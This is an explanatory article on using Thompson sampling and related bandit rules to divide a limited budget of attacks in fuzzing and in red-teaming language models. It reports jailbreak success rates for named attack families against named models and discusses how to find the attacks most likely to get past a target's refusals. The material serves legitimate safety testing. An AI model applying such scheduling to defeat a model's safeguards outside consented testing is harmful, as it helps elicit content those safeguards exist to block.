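# Thompson sampling for dividing a limited adversarial testing budget among attack types

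## The problem: many attacks, few tests

Adversarial testing means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Software testers do this by running a program on very many odd inputs, which is called fuzzing. Testers of AI models do it by sending prompts that try to draw out answers the model should refuse to give, which is called red teaming. Both usually have more attacks available than they can try, so they have to divide a limited number of attempts among them. Thompson sampling is one rule for doing this. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a method for making a series of decisions that balances using what is already known against gathering information that may improve later results.

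A tester might have one target (a chat model about to go on sale), money for 300 attempts, 100 harmful requests that the target ought to refuse, and a library of 30 known attack families, each a group of attacks that share one technique. Trying every family once on every request would take 3,000 attempts, ten times what the tester can pay for. The tester therefore has to leave most combinations untested and choose which ones to try.

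The library is realistic. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks (prompt techniques that get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse) as runnable programs. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) starts from the same 30 and studies the order in which to try them when attempts are limited. *AMT-X* (2026), a study of attacks that run over several messages, puts the cost at about 6.7 cents per attack, so the full 3,000 would cost around $200, which most companies could afford. But testing ten models, each with four possible defence settings, takes 120,000 attempts and costs about $8,000, and tests must be repeated after every update to a model or a defence.

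### Why a fixed ranking can fail

A simple approach is to rank attack families by how well they worked on earlier models and test them in that order. But success on one model only partly predicts success on another, so this ranking is an imperfect guide to a new model.

In 2026 Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge (the model that decides whether an attack succeeded). Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the attacks succeeded on 29.5% of requests on average, but six never succeeded and one, JAIL-CON-CIT, succeeded on 94%. JAIL-CON-CIT scored 100% against Qwen3-14B but 0% against another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, so a tester who used the GPT-5.1 ranking on GPT-OSS-120B would have started with an attack that never succeeded there. An attack called Mousetrap succeeded on 82% of requests against GPT-OSS-120B, although half the attacks scored 0%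 and the average success rate of 9.1% makes the model look very safe. The ranking of whole classes of attack also changed between models. On GPT-5.1, the class that the researchers call "sampling" scored 50.9% and the "victim-in-the-loop" class scored 26.8%, while on GPT-4 they scored 45.0% and 71.5%.

Those ten models differ in maker, size and age, so their disagreement is perhaps unsurprising. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared models that were much more alike. They took small models (one billion parameters) that other researchers had pretrained several times on the same data, gave each the same safety training, and looked at which of 91 attack templates worked best on each. The same template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when the two models shared a pretraining run and differed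 only in the order of the later training examples. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first model, the order was reversed about a quarter of the time on a model from a separate pretraining run.

A fixed ranking still has value. The winner stayed in place 27% of the time, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance among 91 templates. Prompt by prompt, the siblings' rates of answering correlated at 0.811, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak was on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. One-billion-parameter models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact percentages may not hold for commercial models.

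Defences also change the ranking of attacks. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* reports that after a safety filter called LlamaGuard was added to GPT-5.2, the top attack in its historical ranking fell out of the top ten, and the seventh-place attack became the best. The tester therefore wants a method that starts from past results, where there are any, and adjusts as results come in from the new target.

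### The bandit problem

Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), each with an unknown chance of paying out, and must decide which to play next. The gambler learns about a machine only by playing it. Each option is called an arm, and the feedback from one play is called the reward. For the red-teaming tester, an arm is an attack family, and the reward is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The tester doesn't learn whether an attack from any of the other 29 families would have succeeded instead.

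Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem with two coins of unknown bias, a fixed number of tosses and a dollar for each head. If one coin always lands heads and the other never does, a player who alternates between them loses 50 cents per toss compared with always playing the better coin. This is the worst case for alternating. A player who stays with a coin after a head and switches after a tail uses only the last result, but loses at most about 17 cents per toss in the long run. Robbins then showed that the loss per toss can approach zero if the player mostly tosses the coin with the higher average so far, but also returns to each coin at times that are fixed in advance and become increasingly rare.

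The theory calls those returns exploration, which means trying options to learn about them. Exploitation means using the option that looks best so far. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, treat the balance between the two as the defining feature of bandit problems, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that a purely greedy strategy, which only exploits, fails. For example, suppose attack family A succeeds on 10% of attempts and family B on 40%. If the tester tries each once, there is a 6% chance that A succeeds and B fails. B's average is then zero, while A's stays above zero however often A fails later. A greedy tester would therefore never return to B and would spend the rest of the budget on A, which succeeds a quarter as often.

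Exploring 30 attack families with ten attempts each would use up the entire budget of 300, and ten attempts reveal little about a family's success rate. If the true rate is 30%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, enough to rank two families of similar strength in the wrong order.

### Two settings: fuzzers and language models

Much of the evidence on bandit rules in adversarial testing comes from fuzzing. The usual kind of fuzzer is coverage-guided. It tracks coverage, which is how much of the program's code the tests have executed, and uses that as feedback. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025) describes the process. The fuzzer picks a seed, which is a stored input such as a valid image file. It alters the seed with a few mutation operators, each of which makes one kind of change, such as flipping a bit or deleting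 a block of bytes. Then it runs the target program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer sets the input aside for a human to inspect. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer stores it as a new seed. It discards all other inputs and repeats the process millions of times.

A bandit rule can be used at several points in this loop. An arm can be a mutation operator (AFL++, one of the most widely used fuzzers, has 32), a seed, or a whole fuzzer if the tester has several to run. The reward is usually for reaching new code, even if no bug is found, because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code that never runs, as *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2024) explains.

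Fixed rankings have the same weakness here as with language models. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (Karamcheti, Mann and Rosenberg, 2018) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. Operators that insert text only trigger its error handling, while operators that produce unusual numbers reach deeper code. The reverse is closer to true for a server that waits for keyword commands, since a flipped bit is likely to ruin the keyword.

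The red-teaming loop consists of an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker, which may be a fixed template or another language model, uses the chosen attack family to turn a harmful request into a prompt. The target replies, and the judge labels the reply a success or a failure. That label is the reward for the family, so the judge's errors carry over into the tester's estimates of which families work. These errors can be large. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the automatic judge put the average rate of answering at 53%, but an audit of its labels lowered the figure to 28%.

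*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) writes out the computing cost of one such attempt. For a simple template attack it is

2TR + 2JD

where T is the number of parameters in the target, R the length of its reply in tokens (pieces of words), J the number of parameters in the judge and D the length of the text the judge reads. If a second model rewrites the prompt between attempts, that model adds a term of its own. Where the money goes depends on the design. In *AMT-X* the target took about two thirds of the spending. In *AutoRISE* (2026), where three judges read every sample, judging took 54% to 72% of the cost of the two runs, which came to $115.85 together.

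Fuzzing involves far more tests than attacking language models does. *The afl-fuzz approach*, a page of the manual for the fuzzer AFL++, recommends more than 500 executions a second and gives days or weeks as the expected length of most runs. At 500 executions a second, a fuzzer tests about 43 million inputs in a day. The same number of attacks on language models would cost about $2.9 million at the price in *AMT-X*.

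This changes what makes a good allocation rule. A fuzzer can waste a million executions on exploration with little loss, but it needs a quick rule because, as Luo and colleagues point out, more computation spent choosing each input means fewer inputs run. A red-teaming tester already has to wait for a large model to write each reply, so a few extra calculations add almost no delay. But the tester has only 300 results to learn from. A rule that does well in fuzzing may use up the red-teaming budget before it has learned anything useful, and success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in the other.

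### What counts as brute force

Advocates of Thompson sampling usually claim that it beats brute force. But "brute force" can mean at least three procedures, and some are easier to beat than others.

Exhaustive testing tries every combination. In the example this takes 3,000 attempts, and a tester who has to stop at 300 covers only the combinations that happened to come first in the list. AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, had an exhaustive stage that worked through each seed bit by bit. Karamcheti and colleagues reported in 2018 that AFL was almost always stronger without this stage, and AFL++ now leaves it off by default as inefficient.

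Round-robin testing takes the families in turn, as Robbins's alternating player does with two coins, so each family gets an equal share, here ten attempts. Random testing picks a family at random for each attempt. Over 300 attempts the two methods divide the budget similarly, though by luck some families will get only four or five random attempts and others about sixteen. The difference matters more with a budget of only 30, because round-robin tries every family once while random testing leaves about a third of them untried.

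None of these procedures learns from results. The fourth baseline, a fixed ranking, learns only from earlier targets. When the earlier data are good, it is much harder to beat than the other baselines, so an experiment that omits it compares the bandit rule only with weaker alternatives. Without earlier data, the ranking becomes a random order, as *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* points out.

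The AFL++ manual calls the program a "brute-force fuzzer", although it does use its results, because it keeps the inputs that reach new code. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) compares black-box fuzzers, which see nothing inside the program they test and mutate all their seeds uniformly, with coverage-guided fuzzers, which give some seeds more attention and check whether each new input is worth keeping. So when researchers report that a bandit rule for mutation operators beat AFL, that is a harder test than beating random inputs, because AFL already chose its seeds with some care and picked only the mutations at random.

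### What counts as more efficient

Suppose Thompson sampling does better than round-robin on the same 300 attempts. Better at what?

One way of dividing the budget could be better than another because it produces more successes, which is what the reward in a bandit problem counts. A rule that finds an attack family with a 60% success rate and spends 250 attempts on it will get about 150 successes, but the developer will have learned of only one weakness. If the tester's job is to list things to fix, ten families that each worked once are worth more, and round-robin may well produce the longer list. Distinct weaknesses are hard to count, though. AFL++ treats a crash as unique if its path through the program includes a step that no earlier crash had, so, according to its manual, a single bug that can be reached by several routes will inflate the count for a while.

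Or the tester may only want to know whether any attack in the library works on a given request, and how soon. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* reports Success@K, the share of requests on which some attack succeeds within K attempts. It also reports the average number of attempts per request, counting K for a request on which every attempt fails. For example, with K = 5 and three requests, if an attack succeeds on the first attempt for one request, on the third for another and never for the last, Success@5 is two thirds and the average is (1 + 3 + 5) / 3 = 3 attempts. The tester moves on to the next request after the first success, so further successes on the same request don't count.

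The result on any of these measures also depends on the unit used to measure the budget. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, measured the computing work per attempt on one benchmark at 0.6 GPU-seconds (seconds of work by one graphics processor) for its own method and 14.4 for a rival, PIMiner. With the same number of attempts, PIMiner therefore uses 24 times as much computing. But the per-attempt figure leaves out the roughly 90,000 calls to target models that the *AutoPI* attacker made during its training and the tests between stages. Fuzzing experiments often fix the running time instead, for instance at 24 hours, so a slower rule gets through fewer tests.

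## How Thompson sampling picks the next attack

Thompson sampling began as a way to plan medical research. In *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, Thompson (1933) worked out how to calculate, from small samples, the probability that one treatment beats another, so that early results could guide later trials. If treatment X is 80% likely to be better, Thompson sampling gives it to the next patient with 80% probability. Academics largely ignored the idea for almost eighty years, according to Russo and colleagues, although several people rediscovered it independently.

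In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011), Chapelle and Li tested the rule on simulated bandits, online advertisement selection and news recommendations for Yahoo's front page. It did as well as the more popular rules or better, and they argued that it should be a standard baseline. Russo and colleagues name this article as one of two that revived interest in the rule. Their tutorial, released as a preprint in 2017 and published in 2018, covers the version below.

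### The rule for attacks that either succeed or fail

The tester keeps two numbers, α and β, for each attack family. In the simplest case, both start at 1. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β, so a family with 8 successes in 20 attempts has α = 9 and β = 13.

The two numbers define a beta distribution, written Beta(α, β). This is a curve over all possible success rates from 0 to 1, and its height at a rate p is proportional to

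p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The curve is higher at success rates that are more plausible. Beta(1, 1) is flat, which means the tester considers every success rate equally plausible. Beta(9, 13) peaks at 40% and has a mean of 9/22, or 41%. The curve gets narrower with more attempts. Statisticians call the curve before any results the prior and the updated curve the posterior.

Each attempt then takes three steps:

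1. For every family, draw one random success rate from its curve.
2. Attack with the family that has the highest draw.
3. Add 1 to that family's α if the attack succeeded, or to its β if it failed. Leave the other families alone.

A greedy rule differs only in the first step, where it takes the mean of each curve instead of a random draw. Random draws make the tester return to families with a short record, because their curves are wide and sometimes produce a high draw. A family with a long, poor record has a narrow curve around a low rate, so the tester almost never picks it.

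Russo and colleagues give an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 attempts, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. Thompson sampling picks the first 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time, and the second practically never, even though the second and third have the same success rate. These percentages are also the probabilities, given the results so far, that each option is the best of the three.

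### A worked example

Suppose the tester has two families left to choose from. Family A has 8 successes in 20 attempts, so its curve is Beta(9, 13). Family C is untried, so its curve is Beta(1, 1).

C's draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so if A's draw is a, the chance that C's draw is higher is 1 − a. A's draw averages 9/22, so the rule picks C with probability 1 − 9/22 = 13/22, or about 59%.

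If C fails n times in a row, its curve becomes Beta(1, n + 1), and the chance that a draw from this curve exceeds a is (1 − a)^(n+1). The probability of picking C is the average of that quantity over A's draws:

E[(1 − A)^(n+1)] = 13/22 × 14/23 × … × (13 + n)/(22 + n)

This gives 36% after one failure, 22% after two, 6% after five and 1% after ten, as long as A's record stays the same. If C's first attempt succeeds instead, the probability rises to 82%.

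Five failures are weak evidence that an attack never works. A family with a true success rate of 2% fails five times in a row about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ = 0.904), and after that Thompson sampling rarely picks it. If A's true rate is 40% and C's is 2%, C will get roughly nine of the next 300 attempts, which gives the tester about a one in six chance of seeing C succeed at least once. Dividing the attempts equally would give C 150 and raise that chance to 95%.

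A succeeds twenty times as often as C, so dropping C is right for a tester who wants as many successes as possible. But a tester who wants a list of weaknesses to fix will usually miss the one C exploits.

### Starting from past results

A tester with results from earlier targets can use them to set the starting values of α and β. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* does this with

α = κp + ε and β = κ(1 − p) + ε

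where p is the family's past success rate, κ is the number of attempts that the past should count for, and ε is a small constant that keeps both values above zero. The experiment used κ = 5 and ε = 1. Its past rates came from 50 harmful requests, so 50 old results carried the weight of five new ones. A family that used to succeed 40% of the time starts at Beta(3, 4), and a family that never succeeded starts at Beta(1, 6), which is where C stood after its five failures.

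Good past data can save much of a small budget. Suppose that, in the library of 30 families with a budget of 300 attempts, A is known to succeed 40% of the time and the other 29 never work. If those 29 start from flat curves, the highest of their draws will usually beat A's at first. Even after each of them has failed five times, which takes 145 attempts, the rule picks A only 25% of the time. By a rough calculation, A gets about 80 of the 300 attempts, compared with 10 under round-robin. If past data lets the 29 start at Beta(1, 6) instead, A gets about 190.

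Wrong past data can waste attempts, and a larger κ wastes more of them. Suppose a tester uses JAIL-CON-CIT's 94% success rate on GPT-5.1 as past data for GPT-OSS-120B, where the attack never works. With κ = 5, the attack starts with a mean of 81% and must fail seven times before its mean drops below A's 41%. With κ = 50, it must fail 66 times, which uses more than a fifth of the budget.

Underrating a family is harder to correct than overrating it. The tester tries an overrated family many times and soon sees it fail, but tries an underrated family too rarely to learn much about it. With κ = 5, a family that never worked on earlier targets has a 6% chance of beating A on the first attempt. With κ = 50, the chance is about one in 290,000, so if the attack does work on the new target, the tester will almost certainly never discover it.

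Simulations suggest that a flat prior does limited harm when there are many attempts. Chapelle and Li simulated ten arms, one with a success rate of 10% and nine with 8%. These rates are far below the 50% average of a flat prior, but Thompson sampling still did better than its main alternative, UCB. Russo and colleagues found that, in a bandit with three rarely successful arms, Thompson sampling learned more slowly with a flat prior than with one that matched how the rates had been generated. Slower learning would matter more with only 300 attempts.

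### Other rules on the same example

Epsilon-greedy picks a family at random for a fixed share ε of attempts (a different ε from the constant above) and otherwise uses the family with the best average. If it uses the means of the same curves and ε is 10%, it starts by favouring C, whose mean of 50% is higher than A's 41%. One failure lowers C's mean to 33%. From then on C gets half of the random attempts, or 5% of the total, whether it has failed ten times or a hundred. In the example from Russo and colleagues, epsilon-greedy would give the hopeless second option as many random attempts as the promising third. With 30 families, ε = 10% and 300 attempts, each family gets one random attempt on average.

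UCB, short for upper confidence bound, plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. A common version, UCB1, scores each family as

α/(α + β) + √(1.5 ln t / (α + β))

where t is the number of the current attempt. The first term is the mean and the second is a bonus that shrinks as the family gets more attempts. At attempt 21, A scores 0.41 + 0.46, or about 0.86, and C scores 0.50 + 1.51 = 2.01. The tester therefore plays C, and if C keeps failing, plays it seven times in a row before going back to A. UCB1 involves no chance, so the same record always leads to the same choice (apart from ties).

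EXP3 keeps a weight for each family and picks families at random in proportion to their weights. After a success, it multiplies the chosen family's weight by exp(η/q), where q was the probability of picking that family and η is a step size set by the tester. Dividing by q compensates for some families having fewer chances to succeed. If A and C start with equal weights and η is 0.1, a success for A raises its share from 50% to 55%. In this version, a failure leaves the weights unchanged, so C's share falls only when A succeeds.

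EXP3 is slow because it doesn't assume that each family has a fixed success rate. This helps if the target changes during the test, but it makes EXP3 less efficient on a small budget. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) uses EXP3 to choose among 70 jailbreaks, which start with equal weights. After each attempt, EXP3 updates the weights using the single result observed.

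The table shows the chance that each rule picks C next. A's record is fixed at 8 successes in 20, and EXP3 starts with equal weights.

| Failures by C so far | Thompson sampling | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 10%) | UCB1 | EXP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 36% | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 22% | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 50% |

A tester looking for rare weaknesses might prefer UCB1 here, since it gives C the longest early trial. But that much exploration can greatly reduce the total reward. Russo and colleagues simulated a website where each visitor reads down a list of items and clicks on the first appealing one, much as a red-teaming tester tries one attack after another on a request until one works. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice. With 1,000 items, lists of 100 and 20,000 visitors,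 Thompson sampling lost 72 clicks and UCB1 lost 1,223.

Most of that gap came from the size of UCB1's bonus. When the researchers cut the bonus to a twentieth, the loss fell to 115 clicks. On a smaller problem with 50 items, a tuned UCB had a loss of 160, compared with 183 for Thompson sampling. They found the best setting by running the same simulation with many values, which a tester facing a new target can't do. Thompson sampling needed no tuning, but it started with a correct prior. With a flat prior, its loss on the larger problem rose from 72 to 82.

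Differences between the learning rules can also be small compared with their gain over choosing at random. In Chapelle and Li's advertising experiment, which used real advertisements and page visits but simulated clicks, regret was 3.8% for Thompson sampling, 4.1% for the best version of UCB, 5.0% for both a purely greedy rule and the best epsilon-greedy one, and 32% for random choice. Chapelle and Li suggest that the greedy rule did well because the changing mix of visitors and pages made it explore by accident. If so, the greedy rule might do worse against a single unchanging target.

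### Sharing results between similar attacks

In the basic rule, a result for one attack family does not update the estimates for the others. This wastes information if some families tend to work on the same targets. The basic rule also does not account for the request, although an attack may work well on one topic and badly on another. Contextual versions use both the results from other families and the content of the request.

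The linear version describes each attempt by a list of features, such as the class of attack and the topic of the request. Each feature has an unknown weight, and the predicted success of an attempt is the sum of the weights of its features. At each step, the rule draws one complete set of weights from the tester's joint beliefs about them, predicts how every attack family would do on the current request, and tries the family with the highest prediction. The result updates the beliefs about the weights, which changes the predictions for every family that shares a feature with the one just tried.

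For example, suppose a family's predicted score is the sum of a weight for its class and a weight of its own, and the two weights are equally uncertain at the start. The scores of two families in the same class then have a correlation of 0.5. If a result raises the estimate for the first family by ten points, it raises the estimate for the second by five, even though nobody has tried the second.

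Chapelle and Li needed this kind of sharing because they had 66,373 advertisements, too many to learn about one at a time. They used a logistic model, which turns the sum of the weights into a probability. Russo and colleagues tested the benefit of sharing in a simulation of a commuter choosing among routes, where roads in the same part of town tended to be slow on the same days. A version of Thompson sampling that allowed for these links did substantially better than one that treated every road separately. However, the simulated commuter knew the true pattern of links, which a red-teaming tester has to guess. If two families in a class have little in common, failures of one will wrongly count against the other.

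Shukla and colleagues also try contextual rules, in which results on one request can inform the choice of attack for a similar one. They use a sentence embedding model to turn each request into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Neural versions replace the sum with a neural network, which can learn that a feature helps in one setting and hurts in another. Drawing from the posterior is then difficult, because nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. One substitute is to train several networks from different starting points on slightly altered copies of the results, pick one at random for each attempt and play the arm it scores highest. The networks' predictions differ most where there is little data, so picking a network at random varies the choice of arm much as drawing from a wide curve would. In a simulation with 100 arms, Russo and colleagues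 found that 30 such networks were enough for very good results, while smaller groups explored less and could settle on a poor arm too soon.

Another substitute, the Laplace approximation, replaces the true posterior with a bell curve centred on its peak. It is widely used, but Russo and colleagues reported in a later version of the tutorial that it performed worse than a slower, more accurate method on a route-choice problem. All these models also require estimating more than two numbers per family, and 300 results may be too few to train them unless the tester can add results from earlier targets.

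### Running many tests at once

Under the basic rule, the tester waits for each result before making the next choice, but testers usually run many attempts in parallel to save time. Thompson sampling still works fairly well in this case because its choices are random. If ten attempts start together, the tester makes a separate set of draws for each, and in the example about six go to C and four to A. UCB1 would send all ten to C, because the record doesn't change until the first result comes back. Chen, Dong and colleagues describe the same advantage for groups of learning programs that share data. Each program draws from the common posterior, so the group explores in several directions at once.

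Parallel attempts can still waste more of the budget than sequential ones. If C never works, about six of ten parallel attempts would go to it, compared with about three of ten sequential attempts, because each failure in a sequence makes the next choice of C less likely.

Chapelle and Li simulated the effect of late results with ten arms over a million steps, occasionally replacing old arms with new ones. When results arrived every 100 steps instead of after each step, Thompson sampling's regret rose by 27% and UCB's by 54%. When they arrived every 1,000 steps, regret grew to 6.5 times its original level for Thompson sampling and 9.4 times for UCB. A red-teaming tester who launched all 300 attempts at once would get the results too late to use them in choosing attacks.

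*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* delays updating its counts until each request is finished. At the start of a request, it makes one draw per attack and ranks the attacks from highest draw to lowest. It then tries them in that order until one succeeds or five have failed. The second-ranked attack therefore runs only on requests where the first attack failed. Those requests are probably harder than average, so the second attack's recorded success rate may be lower than if it had gone first.

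A tester can also change the batch size as the test goes on. *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* (2021) proves that a version with batches of varying length can match the long-run regret guarantee of the one-at-a-time rule, while the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If the first batch were one attempt and each later batch were twice as long as the one before, nine batches would cover 300 attempts. Batches can start short and lengthen because the curves narrow as results come in, so each new result changes the choice less.

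## What the theory promises and what it assumes

Thompson sampling has a mathematical guarantee that, in the long run, no rule that adapts to every target loses fewer successes while learning which attack family is best. The proof assumes that each family has a fixed success rate and that every success is equally valuable. Neither assumption is quite true of adversarial testing, and a few hundred attempts may be too few for the guarantee to be useful.

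### The lower bound

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a limit on how well any such rule can do. Suppose a tester has T attempts, and family i succeeds at a fixed but unknown rate μᵢ. Let μ* be the rate of the best family, and let Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, which is the average loss from using family i once instead of the best one. The regret R(T) is the expected number of successes lost over all T attempts. When T is large, R(T) is at least about

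ln T × Σ Δᵢ / d(μᵢ, μ*)

The sum Σ runs over every family except the best, and ln is the natural logarithm. The function d, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly results show that a family with success rate p does not have rate q:

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart.

The logarithm comes from the need to avoid giving up on the best family. A tester who makes that mistake loses successes on every later attempt, so the loss grows in proportion to T. To keep the expected loss small, the chance of the mistake has to shrink to about 1/T. Each attempt with a weak family divides the remaining doubt about it by roughly e^d, so reaching 1/T takes about ln T / d attempts, each of which loses Δ successes on average.

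Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give a short proof that compares two bandit problems. Here, these are two targets that are identical except that family i is weak on the first and the best on the second. A good rule should use family i rarely on the first target and often on the second. But only results from family i can show which target the tester has, so the rule must make some attempts with it on both.

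The Lai–Robbins limit covers only rules that do reasonably well on every target, which excludes a fixed ranking of attack families. A tester who always uses the top-ranked family has no regret if that family is the best, but has regret proportional to T if it isn't. A tester who ranks families using records from earlier targets can therefore beat the limit if the records are good, but can do much worse than a learning rule if they are bad.

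Nobody proved that Thompson sampling reaches the limit until 2012. Agrawal and Goyal had shown in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) that its regret grows only with the logarithm of T, but with a larger multiplier than the Lai–Robbins sum. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, closed the gap for attempts that either succeed or fail. They proved that for any ε above zero, R(T) is at most

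(1 + ε) × (ln T + ln ln T) × Σ Δᵢ / d(μᵢ, μ*) + C

where C depends on ε and the success rates but not on T. As T grows, C and ln ln T become small compared with ln T, and ε can be as small as one likes, so the upper and lower limits meet.

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved the same result by a different method. They also proved that, whatever the success rates, the regret with N families over T attempts is at most a constant times √(NT ln T). The average loss per attempt therefore approaches zero as T grows, even on the least favourable target.

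### Ten families and 400 attempts

Suppose a tester has 400 attempts and ten attack families. One family succeeds 30% of the time and the other nine succeed 5% of the time. Round-robin gives each family 40 attempts, for an expected 40 × 0.30 + 360 × 0.05 = 30 successes. Always using the best family would give 120 on average, but the tester doesn't know which family that is.

For a weak family,

d(0.05, 0.30) = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.2005

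Each attempt with a weak family divides the doubt by about 1.22, so dividing it by 400 takes about 30 attempts for each family (ln 400 / 0.2005). Each attempt loses 0.25 successes on average. With nine weak families, the total loss is about 67, which leaves 53 successes.

The table repeats the calculation for larger budgets. The last column subtracts the Lai–Robbins term from the successes of the best family.

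| Attempts | Round-robin | Always the best family | Best family minus the learning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30 | 120 | 53 |
| 4,000 | 300 | 1,200 | 1,107 |
| 40,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 11,881 |

The budget grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last, but the loss from learning less than doubles. At 43 million attempts, about as many as a fuzzer makes in a day, the formula gives a loss of around 200 successes out of 13 million.

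The 53 is only a rough guide. Below about 280 attempts, the formula gives a larger loss than round-robin would have, although a learning rule need not do worse than round-robin. Simulations also show that the real loss can be smaller than the formula suggests. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated 20,000 attempts on ten arms, the best succeeding 10% of the time and the others between 1% and 5%. Thompson sampling had the lowest average regret of the rules they compared, and some of the better rules fell below the formula's supposed minimum, which is possible because that minimum applies only as T goes to infinity.

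Garivier and colleagues found an even larger gap in a simulation with six arms, where Thompson sampling's regret stayed far below the formula's value unless T was extremely large. The best two arms succeeded 5% and 4% of the time. For a budget of 400 trials, the formula gives about 5,300 trials of the 4% arm, which is more than the whole budget.

The proven upper limits on lost successes are no more useful at this scale. In the ten-family case, a tester who never used the best family would lose 100 successes. The guarantee that Agrawal and Goyal quote for UCB1 allows a loss of about 1,735. Their own guarantee for Thompson sampling that does not depend on the families' success rates is 155 times an unstated constant. So for a few hundred attempts, the case for Thompson sampling has to come from simulations and experiments.

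### When there is little to gain

Thompson sampling's advantage over round-robin depends on how much the attack families' success rates differ. If all ten families succeed 7.5% of the time, any allocation rule would produce an average of 30 successes from 400 attempts.

Small differences are nearly as unhelpful. Suppose the best family succeeds 10% of the time and the rest 5%. Round-robin would average 22 successes and always using the best family would average 40, so a perfect rule would gain only 18. The difference is also harder to detect. The formula gives about 360 attempts for each weak family, or more than 3,200 in total. With 400 attempts, a learning rule will spend much of the budget on the weaker families and may do little better than round-robin.

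A budget that is small relative to the number of families has the same effect. In the original case, after five attempts with each family (50 in all), the best family has a 17% chance of having no successes (0.7⁵ = 0.168), while about two of the nine weak families will have at least one. Any rule that relies on these results will often favour the wrong family.

Garivier and colleagues proved that this happens in every bandit problem, for any rule that treats the arms alike at the start. At first, the rule uses all the arms about equally, and the regret grows almost in a straight line, as under round-robin. Then the rule begins to distinguish the arms. The regret grows with the logarithm of T only in the last phase, when the rule has mostly identified the best arm. They warn that real applications may often never reach this phase, especially when there are many arms. A tester with 30 families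 and 300 attempts may well run out of attempts before reaching it.

Regret also compares the tester only with the best single family, a limit that a larger budget does not remove. Suppose family A works on half of the requests and family B works only on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, so the basic theory treats them as equal. But a tester who tried both on every request would succeed on all of them. The contextual rules described earlier can learn such patterns if a request's features show which half it belongs to.

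Shukla and colleagues also measure their method against the best single jailbreak. They estimate that trying about 100 jailbreaks on 1,000 requests would take around 100,000 queries, while a bandit rule needs a number proportional only to the number of requests. This saves queries if the tester wants one strong attack, but a tester who ran all 100,000 would also learn which attack works on which request.

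### When weaknesses run out

The theory counts every success equally, but in bug-hunting the tenth crash from the same bug is worth almost nothing. Counting only new weaknesses as successes helps, but then a family's success rate falls as the tester uses it, and the basic rule adapts slowly. Suppose a family exposes three weaknesses in 12 attempts and has no others left to find. Its curve is Beta(4, 10), with a mean of 29%, and another 26 attempts must fail before the mean drops to 10%.

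Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier propose the Good-UCB rule for this problem in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). The rule estimates how likely each source is to produce something new by adapting the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of items seen exactly once by the number of attempts. If many items have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all.

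For example, suppose family A has 40 successes in 100 attempts, all from three weaknesses that have each appeared several times. No weakness has appeared exactly once, so the estimate for A is zero. Family B has only two successes in 20 attempts, but they came from two different weaknesses, so its estimate is 2/20, or 10%. Ordinary Thompson sampling would nearly always choose A, even though B is the better choice for a tester who wants new weaknesses.

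Always choosing the highest estimate is risky, because an attack family can have an estimate of zero after a few unlucky attempts. Good-UCB therefore adds an allowance for uncertainty, as UCB1 does. It makes fewer discoveries than an ideal rule that knows the true probabilities, and the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts. Battiston, Favaro and Teh (2018) take a Bayesian approach to the same problem. Their rule includes a Thompson sampling step and allows for the same item turning up in several places, as when two attack families exploit one weakness.

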